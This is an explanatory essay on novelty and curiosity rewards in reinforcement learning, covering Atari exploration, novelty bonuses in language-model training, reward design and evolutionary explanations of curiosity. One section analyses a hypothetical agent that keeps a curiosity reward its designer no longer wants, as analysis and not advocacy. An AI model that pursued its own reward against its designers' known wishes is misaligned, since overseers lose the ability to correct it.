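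### Montezuma's Revenge and other Atari games

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of deadly obstacles, collecting keys and opening doors. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards, so a program that acts at random hardly ever scores and has almost nothing to learn from.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave their agent a bonus for unfamiliar screens. Counting visits doesn't work in this game, because the agent sees most screens only once. They used two neural networks instead. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared error:

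‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network does well on screens like those it trained on and badly on others, so a large error is a sign of novelty.

Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Earlier methods without expert demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half. An agent rewarded only with the bonus, not the game's points, also found more than half the rooms. It scored along the way because keys opened doors to new rooms, but it had no incentive to repeat scoring moves once they were familiar, so its scores didn't stay high.

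*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2020) tested how far such gains carry over to other games. The study combined one learning program, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses in turn, and compared the results with Rainbow taking an occasional random action and receiving no bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with three of the bonuses averaged about 5,000 points, while the agent relying on random actions did poorly. Burda and colleagues' bonus did no better than an older one based on estimated visit counts, so much of the progress on this game may have come from better learners rather than better bonuses.

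On five of six other games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference. On the sixth, Gravitar, random actions did much better than the bonuses. Over the full set of 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and did about as much harm on others. The conclusion stayed the same when Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five different games, and when they separately gave the agents five times as much experience on the hard games.

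These agents are now old, but their results fit both sides of the corridor curve. On Montezuma's Revenge, Rainbow scored higher with each bonus than the weaker learners in the original papers had. Rainbow still did poorly without a bonus, so the better learner apparently got more out of the bonuses. The six other games were considered hard because an older learner had failed at them with random exploration. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that stronger learners can now score well on them with random exploration alone.

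The stronger learners still had limitations. According to *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, the agents with bonuses were well below human level on five of the six games. So an agent can stop gaining from a novelty bonus long before it is unbounded, perhaps because visiting new places doesn't fix its remaining limitations.

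### Bonuses for unusual answers

In 2025 and 2026, several groups added novelty bonuses to the training of language models, mostly on mathematics problems. A common training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each answer then gets a score

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation,

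and training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If one answer in four is correct, it scores about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The model can learn only from solutions it already finds by chance, and training tends to make it concentrate on those. Researchers often detect this by measuring *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. GRPO generally raises pass@k when k is small, but with hundreds of samples the model can do worse than it did before training, because it has stopped producing its rarer solutions.

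Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, added a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. They describe each answer by a vector h, the average of the model's internal activations while it processes the answer. The bonus is

β hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the group.

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose three of four answers have the same vector, the fourth answer's vector is at right angles to it, and all the vectors have length 1. With λ close to zero and β at 1, the three matching answers get a bonus of about ⅓ each and the fourth gets about 1.

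With this bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model kept or improved its pass@k at large k, with limited losses at small k. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 samples from this model were as likely to include a correct answer as 256 samples from the same model trained with plain GRPO.

Whether this counts as mitigation depends on what the designer wants. The bonus helps her if she can check many answers and needs only one to be right, but it may lower pass@1, which matters if she will use the model's first answer.

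*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty by how low a probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. The bonus can't exceed a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward, so a wrong answer with a negative reward stays negative however improbable its wording. On four sets of mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 9.2 per cent accuracy before training, 48.2 per cent after training with GRPO, and 50.6 per cent after training with GRPO and the bonus. Two of the sets were AIME exams, where the gain of 2.5 points is less than one extra problem out of 30, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

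Other designs restrict the bonus to correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) compares each correct answer with earlier answers to the same question and with the rest of its group. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures how unlikely a correct answer is according to a reference model, which is frozen because a novelty measure based on the current model would drift during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses Tuyls and colleagues' bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for tasks where no program can check the answer. Without such a check, it is harder to tell useful novelty from useless novelty.

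### Larger models and harder questions

Tuyls and colleagues also tested their novelty measure on nine models without further training. Each model wrote a large pool of answers to a question. The researchers then picked answers one at a time, either at random or by choosing the one that differed most from those already picked, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. Choosing by novelty either didn't help or did harm for the weakest models, such as one with half a billion parameters. It almost always helped for the strongest models, which had up to 32 billion.

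The larger gains for more capable models don't necessarily contradict the conjecture. All nine models were far from unbounded, so they may have been on the rising side of the curve. The measure of novelty also changed with the model, because it depends on the model's internal activations, and a weak model may represent two different proofs as nearly the same vector. A stronger model therefore has both fewer limitations and a better novelty bonus, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

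Varying the difficulty of the questions avoids this problem, because the model stays the same. The gain was largest on the hardest questions, such as the hardest fifth of one set of mathematics problems. On easy questions, the model finds a correct answer quickly however one picks, so there is little loss to recover. This pattern is closer to what one would expect from the conjecture.

Neither of these comparisons involves training with the bonus. Tuyls and colleagues trained only the 7-billion-parameter model with it, and Dai and colleagues only their 4-billion-parameter one, so neither study isolates the effect of capability. A cleaner test would be to train models of several sizes with and without a bonus, using the same outside measure of novelty for all of them and tuning the bonus's weight separately for each size.

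### Keeping the bonus after the limitation has gone

The conjecture concerns designers who choose the best reward for each agent. If a designer improves her agent but keeps the same reward, the guarantee no longer applies, because it covered only the agent she used in the search.

For the bird that couldn't see its worm, the best weights were 0.147 for having eaten and 0.989 for the inverse-recency bonus. An action it last took ten steps ago therefore earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the reward for a meal. Suppose the designer keeps these weights but now lets the bird see the worm and plan perfectly, accounting for how its actions will change the bonus.

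A perfect forager eats 0.158 worms per step, which is worth only 0.158 × 0.147, or 0.023 per step, under the bird's own reward. The bird could gain more by repeating each action every fourteen steps instead of every ten, which raises the bonus from 0.89 to 0.92. It would probably still eat worms it came across, but would have little reason to walk straight to them. This illustration is calculated from the weights, not measured.

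Dai and colleagues did measure something similar. They trained their model with several schedules for the weight of the bonus:

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls steadily | 48.7 |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

The novelty bonus helped only when its weight decreased over time. With a constant weight, the model's behaviour kept fluctuating and the whole gain disappeared.

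The GRPO formula suggests one reason why a small bonus might do more harm as a model improves. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and their bonuses are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Every score would be zero without the bonuses. The formula divides the small differences between the bonuses by their standard deviation, which is also small, so the scores run from about −1.3 to 1.3. The top score is nearly as large as the one an answer gets for being the only correct one in its group. Making the bonuses ten times smaller would hardly change this. A better model gets all its answers right more often, so a growing share of its training would depend on novelty alone. *ExTra* avoids this by adding the bonus after the division.

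Not every novelty bonus should fade. Sorg and colleagues remark that for some of their birds, such as the one that can't see the worm, it is best "to explore persistently and never converge". In these cases the designer should keep the bonus until the bird's limitation disappears.

### The noisy television

Some novelty rewards never run out, even when there is nothing left to learn. Burda and colleagues describe the *noisy-TV problem*, a thought experiment in which an agent gets a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. If the agent finds a television showing random static, it can never predict the next picture, so it may keep watching forever.

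If an agent receives a reward of 1 − p for an event to which it gave probability p, as in the playroom, a fair coin will also give it 0.5 per toss forever, even if its model is perfect. A bird that received 1 per worm and 0.5 per toss would get more reward from watching one toss per step than from eating 0.158 worms per step.

Burda and colleagues distinguish four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the world, a model that can't represent what is going on, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Only the first is a reason to explore, and the third causes the problem in the Dark Room.

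More capable agents may be more vulnerable to distraction by randomness. As an agent's model and training improve, its prediction errors from the other three causes shrink, but those from randomness remain. An agent still rewarded for prediction error will then get most of that reward from random events such as static and coin tosses, and a better planner will be better at reaching them.

The bonus based on two networks is meant to prevent this. The agent has to predict what the fixed network computes from the current screen, not what the next screen will be, and the same screen always gives the same numbers. Heads and tails soon become familiar because they are only two pictures. Static is harder because every picture is new, so the bonus fades only if the second network learns to predict the fixed network's output for static it has never seen. Rewarding the agent for how much its predictions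 improve also avoids the problem in principle, but Burda and colleagues note that measuring this improvement tends to take too much computation.

A language model can earn a novelty reward by generating random text. When Tuyls and colleagues made their models choose words much more randomly, picking answers by novelty stopped helping. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being correct. Giving the bonus only to correct answers removes the incentive to produce such answers, as long as a program can check them for correctness.

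### Turning the bonus down

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, set out to reduce the novelty bonus automatically when it stops helping. In their example, an agent is near a long, empty corridor, and the task's rewards are in another part of the map. Every place is new at first, so the agent can collect more total reward by wandering down the corridor than by going to the task's rewards. The bonus from Burda and colleagues helped greatly on Montezuma's Revenge, but on James Bond, another Atari game, an agent without it did much better.

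Their solution is a constraint: an agent with the bonus must earn as much of the designer's reward as the best agent without it. Nobody knows in advance how much that is, so they train two policies together. One maximises only the designer's reward, r_E. The other maximises

(1 + α) r_E + r_I,

where r_I is the bonus and α starts out small. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each also learns from what the other has collected. From time to time the program compares them by the designer's reward and adjusts α:

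α ← α − β (return of the policy with the bonus − return of the policy without it)

If the policy with the bonus is 50 points behind and β is 0.01, α rises by 0.5, which gives the designer's reward more weight. If that policy is ahead, α falls and the bonus gets more weight again. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge neither policy scores, so the difference is zero and α does not rise to limit the bonus. This is the same comparison the designer first made between two birds, but it now continues throughout training.

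Chen and colleagues report that their method matched the better of the two ordinary agents on both games and brought consistent gains across 61 Atari games. The method never removes the bonus completely, because r_I keeps some weight however large α becomes. It also works only where the designer can measure what she wants while the agent is learning.

### Why the agent would not drop the bonus itself

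The rule for α isn't part of the reward that either policy maximises. Without such a rule, would a capable enough agent notice that its curiosity had become useless and give it up?

The definitions suggest that the improved bird would not remove its own novelty bonus. Suppose it can press a button that takes the bonus out of its reward. To decide, it predicts what will happen if it presses the button and if it doesn't, and compares the two futures using its present reward, the only one it has. If it presses the button, it will afterwards walk straight to each worm, repeat the same few routes and collect less novelty. That future is worse by its present reward, so it doesn't press the button.

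The bird may know that its designer cares only about worms, but this wouldn't change its decision, because its reward depends on eating and on neglected actions, not on what the designer wants. Greater intelligence would help it predict both futures more accurately, but it would still use the same reward to compare them.

Once an instrumentally curious bird can see the worm, the same reward that made it look around gives it a reason to stop. A terminally curious agent may also stop if its reward fades, as a count bonus does, or as the learned reward did after the agent found the goal. But in those cases, the designer or the search put the stopping rule into the reward.

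The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee what the button does. A simple Q-learner might press it by accident and never go back to being curious.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

Other added rewards can also stop being useful as agents become more capable. A reward is *overfitted* to a learner if it works well only because of that learner's particular weaknesses.

In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for an agent with 20,000 steps to live penalised fish, because learning to fish took too long. If the designer extends the agent's life to 50,000 steps and keeps the penalty, the agent will go on eating worms and collect about 2,000 points. On the rough figures given earlier, an agent that learned to fish would collect about 2,800. The reward for height in Acrobot carries a similar risk for an arm with better control.

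Designers of much larger systems also fit rewards to the particular learner. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how the researchers behind OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota, combined many signals from the game into a reward and adjusted the weights several times. With a reward only for winning and losing, the program learned about ten times more slowly and its progress stalled for a while. Sony's researchers first rewarded their Gran Turismo agent for progress around the track. When the opponent was fast enough, the agent followed it to avoid risking a collision, so the researchers added a reward for overtaking.

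Each correction responds to what a particular program did or failed to do. It may also suit other programs, but watching one learner can't establish that. To find out, a designer has to try the same reward with different learners, as Zheng and colleagues did when they gave a learned reward to Q-learners, or search for a reward again after each major improvement to the agent.

### A reward as evidence of what the designer wants

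Another possibility is to build an agent that doesn't take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It starts from Singh and colleagues' reward design problem but assumes that the designer, rather than the agent, is bounded. The reward differs from what she wants because she overlooked something.

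In one example, a designer builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She tests it in places that have no lava, so she never thinks to penalise lava. When the robot later encounters lava, its reward gives it no reason to avoid it.

*Inverse reward design* has the robot ask which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to pick the one she did. The probability of her choosing reward r̃ if her true reward is r* is proportional to

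exp( β × expected true return, in the training world, of the behaviour r̃ leads to ).

β sets how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible r*. A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would have had equally good results with the same reward, because there was no lava to cross. The reward therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, and it should keep both possibilities in mind.

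The second step is cautious planning. Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses lava, while the detour takes eight and avoids it. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and crossing lava carries a penalty of either 0 or 100. The direct route is better by 4 if the lava penalty is 0 and worse by 96 if it is 100, so a cautious robot takes the detour. In simulated worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided the lava, while a robot that took its reward literally drove through it.

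The same inference could give a curious bird a reason to stop being curious, if it knew enough about its own past. To apply the formula, the bird would need to know how a bird behaves with each reward the designer might have chosen. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists this among the method's known inputs, along with the chosen reward and the available alternatives.

For a bird that can't see the worm, the novelty-heavy reward led to about 409 worms in 10,000 steps and the plain reward to about 1. With β at 0.01, a designer who wants worms would be about e^4.08, or 59, times as likely to choose the novelty-heavy reward as the plain one. The improved bird could reasonably conclude that the designer may have wanted worms and used the novelty bonus only to get them.

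If the bird forgets how limited it was, the same reasoning misleads it. A bird that sees the worm and plans well would have eaten about 1,580 worms with the plain reward. A designer who wanted worms and expected such a bird would have had little reason to choose the novelty reward, so the improved bird would infer that she values wandering for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their calculations that the designer expects a nearly optimal robot. This suits their problem, but to interpret a reward chosen to compensate for a weakness, the bird would have to replace that assumption with a record of what it used to be unable to do.

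## Evolution as the designer of rewards

Nobody chose an animal's rewards, so a real bird has no designer whose wishes it could work out. But natural selection may have shaped its rewards in much the same way as the outer search shaped those of the simulated birds. The step from simulated animals to real ones rests on four premises:

1. Selection acts on fitness, roughly the number of descendants an animal leaves.
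2. During its life, an animal learns from reward signals, and some of these are inborn.
3. Offspring inherit some of their parents' inborn rewards, so rewards that raise fitness across a population's environments tend to spread.
4. Animals are bounded learners, and for bounded learners the rewards that raise fitness include rewards for exploring.

If all four claims are true, animals will tend to enjoy exploring even when they expect nothing from it. Clark Hull could have accepted the first three, which apply just as well to hunger and thirst. The simulated birds matter mainly for the fourth.

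### A difference of degree

Singh and colleagues also concluded that extrinsic rewards differ from intrinsic ones in having a shorter link to reproductive success. Sex is more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, add that the complexity of the link matters too. Eating keeps an animal alive to breed, whereas exploring a valley helps only if the animal learns something there, remembers it, and later needs it.

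Their simulations fit this view. Neither drinking in the world with food and water nor opening a box in the other world adds to fitness. Most people would call a reward for drinking extrinsic and a reward for playing with boxes intrinsic, but the same kind of search produced both.

Singh and colleagues also suggest why typical intrinsic rewards, such as those for novelty and surprise, depend so much on what goes on inside the animal. Surroundings vary from one generation to the next, while memory and ways of learning stay much the same. A taste for whatever the animal hasn't tried lately is useful as long as its memory and planning have the same gaps, even in places where a taste for one kind of berry would be useless because that berry doesn't grow there.

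The continuum describes how directly a rewarded behavior contributes to fitness, but not how the reward feels or works in the animal. A reward for exploring can be as primary as a reward for eating, so an animal can value exploring for its own sake even though exploring is only distantly linked to reproduction. How direct the link is also depends on circumstances. For a starving animal in an unfamiliar forest, exploring contributes to survival almost as directly as eating.

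### Why value anything besides descendants?

Economists have asked a similar question about *utility*, their measure of how much an agent values something. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people value food and sex if only descendants count in evolution. They argue that an agent who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do best by valuing descendants alone. It would eat whenever eating improved its chances of leaving descendants, and any extra liking for food could only lead it to eat when it shouldn't. An agent without that understanding can gain from also valuing things that help it leave descendants, such as food.

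In their model, an agent makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as a chance to eat. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. These probabilities vary from one situation to another, and the agent gets a noisy signal of each. It must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, even if some signals are more reliable than others.

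Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, and the act of eating has a utility of y. The agent eats if

y + estimate of p > estimate of q.

Let Δ be the true difference, p − q, and let δ be the agent's estimate of it. The agent then eats whenever δ is greater than −y. If the true difference tends to rise with the estimate, the value of y that gives the agent the best chance of success satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

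The agent should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. If this is already true when y is zero, the agent doesn't need to like food.

One of their examples shows how a liking for food helps. The agent observes p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of q is always ⅓, but the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. It therefore overrates going without food, on average, and refuses too many meals. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best y is ⅓. From their figures one can work out the chance of success:

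| Agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Values only success | 50.0% |
| Also values eating, with y = ⅓ | 52.5% |
| Knows the true value of q | 55.6% |

Liking food recovers four-ninths of the loss that the bad signal causes. This is mitigation in the sense of the optimal reward problem, though the agent's limitation here is poor information rather than a short look-ahead.

The utility of an act makes up for what the agent fails to understand about the act's value, rather than measuring that value. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people who like sex and know what leads to it need no separate liking for courtship. This utility also matters only in close decisions, because a slightly stronger liking can't change a clear choice. In another of their examples, selection favours a mild dislike of accepting even though the agent's estimates of both options are right on average.

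By this reasoning, selection should favour terminal curiosity only where animals fail to see how useful exploring is. If an animal always recognised when exploring would be useful, it would not need to enjoy it.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes tastes rather than giving animals better beliefs because tastes are much easier to change. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste improves fitness more, however complicated the reasons. Producing a brain born with knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take far more trial and error. They estimate that a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

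However, the model can't directly explain a reward for exploring, because its agent makes only one decision and has no later use for anything it learns.

### Snakes and mushrooms

Samuelson and Swinkels come closer to the topic of exploration when they ask why many people fear snakes, even ones they know to be harmless, while few fear mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the traveller notices nothing. Suppose also that eating a poisonous mushroom has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing death, and otherwise makes the eater very ill.

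Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the swamp has poisonous snakes, and the same chance that the mushroom is poisonous. The mushroom is twice as dangerous on any one occasion, but someone who survives being poisoned by it knows to stop eating it, while someone who crosses the swamp safely learns almost nothing about the snakes and goes back. A person who plans to cross the swamp 1,000 times has about a 3.2 per cent chance of dying from a bite. A person who plans to eat the mushroom 1,000 times, but stops after the first illness, has a 0.01 per cent chance of dying from the poison.

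Natural selection should therefore favour a fear of dangers that may kill us before we discover our mistake, and that fear should persist even when we think it is unfounded. By the same reasoning, inborn curiosity should be stronger about things that usually give some warning before they harm us.

### What shape should the rewards have?

Arthur Robson gave another reason for intermediate rewards in a 2001 article on why nature would give individuals utility functions at all. As Samuelson and Swinkels summarise it, his agents must learn from experience, for example, which foods suit a new environment. If they value only descendants, they have too few observations to learn from.

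Suppose that a good diet gives each of an animal's offspring a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and a poor diet 40 per cent. If the animal tries each diet for three births, the good diet has only a 54 per cent chance of producing more survivors than the poor one. The six births also take up much of the animal's breeding life, whereas an animal that values certain nutrients gets feedback from every meal.

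In 2007 Luis Rayo and Gary Becker considered what scale such feedback should use. They treated happiness as a measuring instrument that has a limited range and can't register very small differences. For example, happiness might run from 0 to 10, and an animal might be unable to feel a difference smaller than 1. If the scale covers everything from 0 to 1,000 worms evenly, prospects of 440 and 460 worms differ by only 0.2 and feel the same. If it covers 400 to 500 worms, they differ by 2, which the animal can feel. Selection should then favour a scale that moves with what the animal can currently expect. Rayo and Becker used this to explain why happiness depends on habit and on comparison with others, since an animal's past and its peers are both evidence of what it can achieve.

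Samuelson and Swinkels found a different reason for utility to depend on more than what a person gets. Suppose a hunter is fairly good at judging whether today is a good day to hunt, but poor at judging whether it is safe to skip a meal. A strong liking for meat would send him out on days when he should stay at home, while a weak one would let him pass up a steak in front of him. He does best with a moderate liking for meat and an added displeasure at leaving food in view uneaten. In one of their numerical examples, eating adds ⅛ to his utility and refusing food in view subtracts ¼, so the push towards eating is three times as strong when the food is there.

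A reward that adjusts to past experience can weaken motivation. If an animal foresaw that it would soon get used to a better territory, it might not fight for one. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that selection may reduce this problem by separating the satisfaction that guides a choice from the satisfaction that follows it. This could explain psychologists' reports that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

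### Never satisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), used the optimal reward framework itself to study habituation and comparison. Their agents are Q-learners with the reward

w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the designer's reward. The second term is the difference between r and what the agent has come to expect from the same action. It represents habituation, because a meal brings less reward as the agent gets used to it. The third term compares r with an *aspiration level*, ρ, which the designer sets. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level, and tuned the learning rate and the share of random actions.

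The agents lived in grids with walls, where food was worth 1 and poison −1. These are the average totals of the designer's reward over a life:

| World | Designer's reward | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
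| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moves to a random square after eating | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because every square without food falls short of the aspiration level, which makes squares the agent hasn't visited look better.

Habituation helps most when the food moves. With γ = 0.99, an agent with the designer's reward comes to value the food's square at 100 and keeps returning to it long after the food has gone. In a simple version with four squares, an agent with both extra terms valued that square at only about 1. After the food disappeared, the agent's estimate for that square soon fell below its estimates for other squares.

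These rewards can also do harm. If the aspiration level is too high, the agent becomes pessimistic about everywhere it goes and learns a poor policy. If it is below zero, the agent gets a positive reward in empty squares and may never look for food. When agents with these rewards have many similar options, they also stay dissatisfied without doing any better.

In the large grid, some agents that only compared rewards with an aspiration level began to avoid food. Dubey and colleagues studied this in a version where eating sent the agent back to the start. The agent passed through the starting squares often and fell short of its aspiration level each time, so it came to value them very low. It then took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Habituation prevented this because, once the agent expected a very bad result from a square, getting nothing there was better than it expected.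 Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through life also helped.

Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's reward at each moment as a rough measure of its happiness. By that measure, the agents that got the most food were moderately unhappy.

It is unclear how much this explains about people, because the aspiration level comes from the designer and not from watching other agents. With a fixed level, the comparison term is the designer's reward minus a constant, which for a Q-learner has the same effect as optimistic starting values. With γ at 0.99, an aspiration level of 0.9 is equivalent to starting every estimate at 90, when the most any square can be worth is 100.

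The habituation term has an equivalent too. Putting it into the Q-learning update and rearranging gives

Q ← Q + α(1 + w₂) [ w₂r/(1 + w₂) + (γ/(1 + w₂)) max Q′ − Q ],

where Q′ stands for the estimates in the next state. This is ordinary Q-learning with a faster learning rate and a heavier discount. If w₂ is 1, the learning rate doubles and the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.495.

As long as the aspiration level stays fixed, every reward in Dubey and colleagues' search makes the agent behave like one that keeps the designer's reward but has different starting values, discount and learning rate. Their results still show how discontent could be useful, but not that it does anything that better choices of those three settings couldn't. Selection could have changed the settings instead.

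### How closely selection resembles a designer

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the researchers score every life and keep the reward with the highest average score, which nobody does in nature. Ackley and Littman (1992) came closer to the natural process in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, where they asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. In their artificial world, learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

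Singh and colleagues note that this simulation evolved secondary rewards directly. Its organisms could, in effect, inherit a sense of which situations were promising, whereas a Q-learner has to learn this from its primary rewards. The result supports the idea that inherited evaluations and learning can work together under selection. But Ackley and Littman mainly compared learning with evolution, and testing the fourth premise would require comparing curious organisms with incurious ones.

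Selection also might not find the best reward, so the guarantee for optimal rewards may not apply. A gene for curiosity only has to do better than the alternatives present in the population, and chance can still eliminate it. Singh and colleagues accept this and say their argument concerns rewards that confer an advantage over others. Samuelson and Swinkels assume conditions under which small changes in taste lead steadily to the best value. Where those conditions fail, selection may stop at a reward that is better only than similar rewards.

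The model also assumes that the success of one agent's tastes doesn't depend on what the others do, which may be wrong for curiosity. If a bird can find worms by following a more adventurous one, it gets much of the benefit of exploring without the risk. Curiosity might then be an advantage only while it is rare, and a search that tests each bird alone would miss this.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows in enough detail what environments our ancestors lived in, or how well they could plan and remember. In Fish-or-Bait, changing only the agent's lifespan moved the penalty from fish to worms. With that much freedom, one can probably find an environment and a set of limitations to explain almost any taste after the fact. Testing the evolutionary account of curiosity would require independent evidence of an animal's limitations and surroundings, and a prediction of when it should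 be curious.

Finally, the simulations were given much of what selection would have had to produce. Singh and colleagues chose what a reward could depend on, such as how recently the bird had taken an action or whether a box was open, and the search set only the amounts. Zheng and colleagues' reward network was not given a measure of novelty, but its training method has no close counterpart in natural selection. The case for the fourth premise is therefore strongest for animals whose nervous systems already register, for other reasons, how familiar something is, since selection would then only have to attach a reward to that signal.

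## Whether human and animal curiosity compensates for limited planning

A taste for exploring could have spread among animals for several reasons. The optimal reward problem suggests that animals enjoy finding things out because they can't calculate what information is worth. That calculation quickly becomes unmanageable, but an animal that likes novelty can explore without attempting it.

The hypothesis is that curiosity is an inborn tendency in people and animals to value some information for its own sake, and that it spread because their ancestors couldn't compute what information was worth to them. If this explanation of its origin is right, the tendency would not have spread among animals that could do the calculation.

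A related idea is that curiosity still serves as a shortcut, so that people who are too busy or hurried to plan fall back on a liking for the unknown. The hypothesis doesn't strictly require this, but experimenters can test the idea directly by making planning harder and seeing whether people explore more or less.

### Five other explanations

Perhaps curiosity makes up for ignorance instead of limited computation. A chess player who can't see ten moves ahead lacks computing power, because the rules and the position already determine the answer. A traveller who doesn't know that hills can hide rivers lacks knowledge that thinking harder won't supply. The bird that couldn't see its worm best supports this view, since it gained the most from a novelty bonus when its look-ahead was unlimited. Samuelson and Swinkels's agents also had poor information but no trouble computing. If terminal curiosity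 makes up for ignorance, it should be strongest in species whose senses and surroundings hide the most from them, however well they plan. If it makes up for limited planning, it should be weaker in species that plan well, even where much is hidden.

Curiosity may also prepare people for tasks they can't foresee. A child who takes a clock apart might need to understand gears twenty years later. In 2020 Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths, who also co-wrote *The pursuit of happiness*, proposed a rational analysis in which curiosity is directed at whatever knowledge is most likely to be useful later. They used it to reconcile two older theories, that people are most curious about what is new to them and that they prefer things of moderate complexity.

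A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose that after h encounters with a subject a person knows a share 1 − e^(−h) of it, so a little more exposure adds knowledge in proportion to e^(−h). If every subject is equally likely to matter later, the least familiar one is the most useful to explore. But if subjects tend to recur in proportion to how often they have come up before, the expected benefit is proportional to h × e^(−h), which is zero for a new subject, highest at h = 1, and close to zero for a very familiar one. On this account, curiosity should change as soon as people learn that they will need a different kind of knowledge, whereas a fixed taste for novelty should not.

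Some curiosity may only look as if it is valued for its own sake because an observer has missed its purpose. A monkey that works for a chance to look out of a window may be checking for rivals or food. If curiosity is planned information-seeking, it should increase with the number of chances to use the information and disappear when there are none. It should also decrease when something interferes with planning.

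Adults may be curious out of habit. They have asked questions all their lives and often benefited from the answers, so finding out could have become a secondary reward. Infants explore early, which counted against Hull's theory and is a good argument that some curiosity is inborn, but an adult's interest in exam results or stock prices could still be learned. A learned interest should fade if the information is repeatedly useless, though a habit that was rewarded only occasionally might last a long time.

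Finally, the pleasure of finding out might be a by-product of how brains predict rewards. Suppose an animal's expectation of a reward runs from 0 to 1, and a cue gives it pleasure equal to the square of its expectation after the cue. A cue that reveals the result of an even gamble gives a pleasure of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, or 0.5 on average. A meaningless cue leaves the expectation at 0.5 and gives a pleasure of 0.25. Because the animal enjoys good news more than it minds bad news, it will prefer the informative cue even though it has no interest in information for its own sake. If this is the explanation, people should seek out good news and avoid bad news, even when both are equally informative.

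### Paying for news that changes nothing

The clearest evidence of terminal curiosity comes from experiments in which the information can't affect the outcome. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two rhesus monkeys to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. Whatever the monkey chose, it was equally likely to receive about a millilitre of water or 0.04 millilitres. One colour led to a symbol that revealed the amount a little over two seconds in advance, while the other led to a symbol unrelated to the amount.

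Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost always. The monkeys might have wanted the information to prepare their mouths for the water. To test this, the researchers ran a second version in which another symbol revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it arrived, whichever colour the monkey had chosen. Both monkeys still preferred to know at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

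Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 neurons that probably release dopamine, a chemical messenger important in learning from rewards. They had selected neurons that responded to the prospect of water, and found that many of these also fired more when the informative target appeared. The average difference was modest, with a randomly chosen response to the informative target being stronger than one to the other target about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. In the monkey whose preference varied from day to day, the difference was larger in sessions when it chose information more often.

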